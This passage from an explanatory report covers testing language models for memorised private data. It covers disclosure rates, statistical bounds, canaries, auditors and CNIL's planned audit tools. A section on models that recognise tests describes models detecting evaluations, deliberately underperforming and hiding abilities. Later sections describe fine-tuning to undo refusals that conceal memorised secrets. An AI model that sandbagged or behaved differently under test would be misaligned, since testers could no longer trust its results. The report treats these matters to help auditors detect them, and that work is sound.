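| OLMo 3, English | 41.4% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

To compare ordinary use with extraction, they calculate

score = p / (p + c)

where p is how much the model reproduces in an ordinary setting and c is how much it reproduces under extraction. A score of 0.5 means equal amounts. For OLMo 3 with everyday sentences, the score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.0), or about 0.08. With no prompt it is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or about 0.82.

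Everyday sentences drew out far less training text than extraction did. Empty prompts drew out as much or more in three of the four pairings. The exception was DFM Decoder's English data, because the model mostly writes Danish when given no prompt.

Most of the long passages that the models reproduced unprompted were software licences, code and templates, which few people would mind seeing repeated. In Danish, DFM Decoder mainly reproduced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. But some of the reproduced text was rare. In 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, the longest copied passage began with 50 tokens that occur only once in the training data. The figure under extraction was 5.1%, so a developer that tested only extraction would have missed the higher rate in unprompted outputs.

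The score is a proportion, so a low score doesn't mean disclosures are rare. A model that copies training text in 0.8% of ordinary outputs and 9% of extraction attempts gets the same score as one that copies it in 0.0008% and 0.009%. A developer should publish both rates along with the score.

These results also don't transfer directly to a chatbot. The models weren't trained as assistants, and that training could make them reproduce more or less text. The method counts only long, nearly exact matches, so it would miss the choir member's ten digits and a paraphrase of the patient's diagnosis. The everyday sentences weren't real requests either. Somebody who wants to know about the patient will type his name, but Barmina and colleagues didn't test prompts that mention a subject without quoting the document, which they leave for future work.

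Extraction tests have a similar gap, because an attack may fail only because it was poorly designed. The March 2026 study of suppressed books shows how much more a model can reveal after fine-tuning. Anyone who claims that a model can't readily be made to reveal something should therefore report what the testers tried, how long they spent, and whether they could change the weights. If a model's weights are published, testing it without changing them isn't enough.

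### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a tester sends a model n independent requests and sees no disclosures. If the true rate of disclosure is q, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time.

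In one PropMe test, DFM Decoder continued everyday Danish sentences, and none of its roughly 10,000 outputs was a complete copy of Danish training text at least 50 tokens long. The true copying rate could well be zero, but the test can't show that. If each output counts as one trial, the upper bound on the rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which allows up to 30,000 copies over 100 million requests. The bound should be looser, because the outputs came from only 1,000 different sentences, continued ten times each. If each sentence counts as one trial, the bound is 0.3%, which allows up to 300,000 copies.

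A tester would need 300 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one disclosure in 100 million requests, and the bound would still apply only to requests like those in the test. Suppose ten of the 100 million requests ask about the clinic patient. A random sample of 10,000 requests has about one chance in a thousand of including any of them, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that his information is safe. Testers have to ask about private people's health deliberately, in many wordings, and report those results separately from the average.

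A developer checking for a particular secret can do better than sampling by calculating the probability of a given answer directly. If the model has a one-in-a-trillion probability of giving the choir member's number after a certain question, and 100 million people ask that question, there is only about one chance in 10,000 that any of them will get the number. Measuring a probability that small by sampling would take an impossible number of trials, but each calculation covers only one question and one way of writing the answer. A filter or a web search can also change what users see, so the developer has to test the finished product as well.

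### Testing for a secret without spreading it

A tester has to know the patient's diagnosis to rank it or look for it in a model's answers. This isn't a problem when testing whether a model recites Harry Potter, because anyone can buy the book. But a developer that wanted to test for every confidential fact in its training data would first have to list those facts, and the list would be a tempting target for thieves. Every successful test would also disclose a secret to one more person.

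Testers can avoid such a list by looking for types of information, such as anything that looks like a private phone number. But then they can't tell whether the model memorized a number or invented it, and calling it to check would bother the kind of person the test should protect.

A developer can test a model without exposing anyone's real secrets by adding invented patients to the training data, in varying numbers of copies, and then asking about them as a stranger, an employer and a treating doctor would. This is the best way to compare training methods and to check whether the model has the disposition its developer chose. But the developer has to plan it before training, and the results apply to the real patient only as far as the invented records resemble his. If hackers' copies of his file spread to a hundred sites, the developer can learn little about his case from an invented record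 that appeared twice.

The people concerned could also test for their own information, since they already know it. The choir member can ask a chatbot for her number without telling another person what it is. If the model's weights are public, she or a technically skilled friend can run the test at home and rank her number against others by probability. A commercial chatbot gives her only a handful of answers and no probabilities, so she can't conclude much from a refusal or a wrong number. She also shouldn't type the number into the chat, because the developer may train its next model on the conversation.

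A developer could build a tool that takes her number, ranks it and deletes it. But unless the developer first checked each user's identity and limited the number of attempts, strangers could enter guesses and learn as much from the rankings as from having their guesses confirmed. Even such a tool would help the patient only if he suspected that a model had memorized his record.

A trusted auditor could test on behalf of people who don't suspect that a model has memorized their information. The auditor would need access to the model's probabilities, and preferably to the training data, and should be legally required to keep what it learns confidential. In the patient's case, the clinic has the original files and could let the auditor test for them on a secure computer. The auditor would report only how many the model had memorized, and the clinic could then contact the patients affected. Another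 organisation would still see the files, so the clinic would need a legal basis for sharing them, and some patients might refuse.

Regulators have begun to build tools for such audits. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project in which CNIL, the French data protection authority, would work with the national cybersecurity agency and other public bodies to develop software for privacy tests on AI models. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies and public bodies to try the software from April 2026, with its release planned for that autumn. One method it describes is membership inference, but a clean result from that test alone doesn't prove that a model holds no personal data.

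In its invitation, CNIL warns that the tests may themselves count as processing personal data. It requires participants to obtain their models and data lawfully, work in a secure environment, restrict access and keep a record of what they do. A developer that downloaded the hacked files from a forum would struggle to meet the requirement for lawful data, which is another reason to involve the clinic. CNIL also says that nobody may base a decision about an individual on the results. That rule is sensible for trials of new software, but it means the trials can't settle one patient's request for erasure.

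An auditor's independence matters as much as the software it uses. If the developer chooses the canaries, the questions and the version of the model, the results may be accurate but not apply to the model customers use. The auditor should therefore choose the tests after the developer has committed to a version, and repeat them when the developer changes the model or its filters.

### When a model recognises a test

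A test of ordinary behaviour is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Barmina and colleagues cite research showing that models can detect evaluations and adapt to them, deliberately underperform, and hide abilities that testers try to draw out. These problems are less likely to affect their experiment, because they used models without assistant training to continue everyday sentences and verified every copy by searching the data. They are a bigger concern for a chatbot that has learned from many examples what a privacy test looks like.

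Invented secrets can easily make a test recognizable. A patient called Jane Sample who lives on Example Street and has the phone number 0123456789 doesn't look real. A model might refuse to discuss her because the question resembles a test, then answer a similar question about a real patient. The developer would conclude that the model is more discreet than it is.

Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test by asking the same question in two versions that differ only in how obvious the test is. Suppose a model reveals the diagnosis in 1 of 1,000 conversations about obviously invented patients, and in 20 of 1,000 where the names and addresses are realistic. The difference is too large to be luck, and the higher rate is the better guide to ordinary use. Equal rates are some reassurance, but the realistic version may contain a clue the testers overlooked. The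 developer should therefore also monitor a sample of real conversations, with strict limits on who can read them, and compare their disclosure rate with that of the tests.

### Ignorance or concealment

A model that declines to give the choir member's number may or may not have memorized it. A stranger shouldn't be able to tell which, but an auditor needs to, because fine-tuning can make a model reveal a memorized number it previously withheld.

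Ranking is the most direct way to do this. If a model always refuses to give her number but assigns it a higher probability than a million random alternatives, it has almost certainly memorized the number. A rank near the middle is weaker evidence that the model has not memorized it, because the number might still come out after a different prompt, such as the heading of the choir's membership list. The auditor should therefore repeat the ranking with several prompts.

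Unlearning methods such as gradient ascent can overshoot and push a secret's probability too low. If a six-digit secret ranks last among the million possible numbers, its exposure is zero, but a model with no information about the secret would rank it last only one time in a million. The training has therefore left a trace of the secret, and anyone who can see the probabilities could find it by looking for the least likely number.

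Auditors can also compare versions of the model. A commercial developer rarely has a version that never saw the text, but it has the weights from before it trained the model to refuse. If the earlier version gives out the choir member's number and the later one doesn't, the auditor should suspect that the later version still contains the number but has been trained not to reveal it, and look further.

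The auditor can then try to undo the suppression by fine-tuning a private copy of the model on unrelated text and asking again. This test needs a control, because a copy that no longer refuses may make up answers about anyone. Suppose the copy names epilepsy in 60 of 100 answers about the patient, but in only 2 of 100 about invented men of the same age. Unless something else in the training data points to his condition, the weights probably still hold his diagnosis. The developer can then truthfully tell him that it has blocked the model from revealing his record, but not that it has deleted the record.
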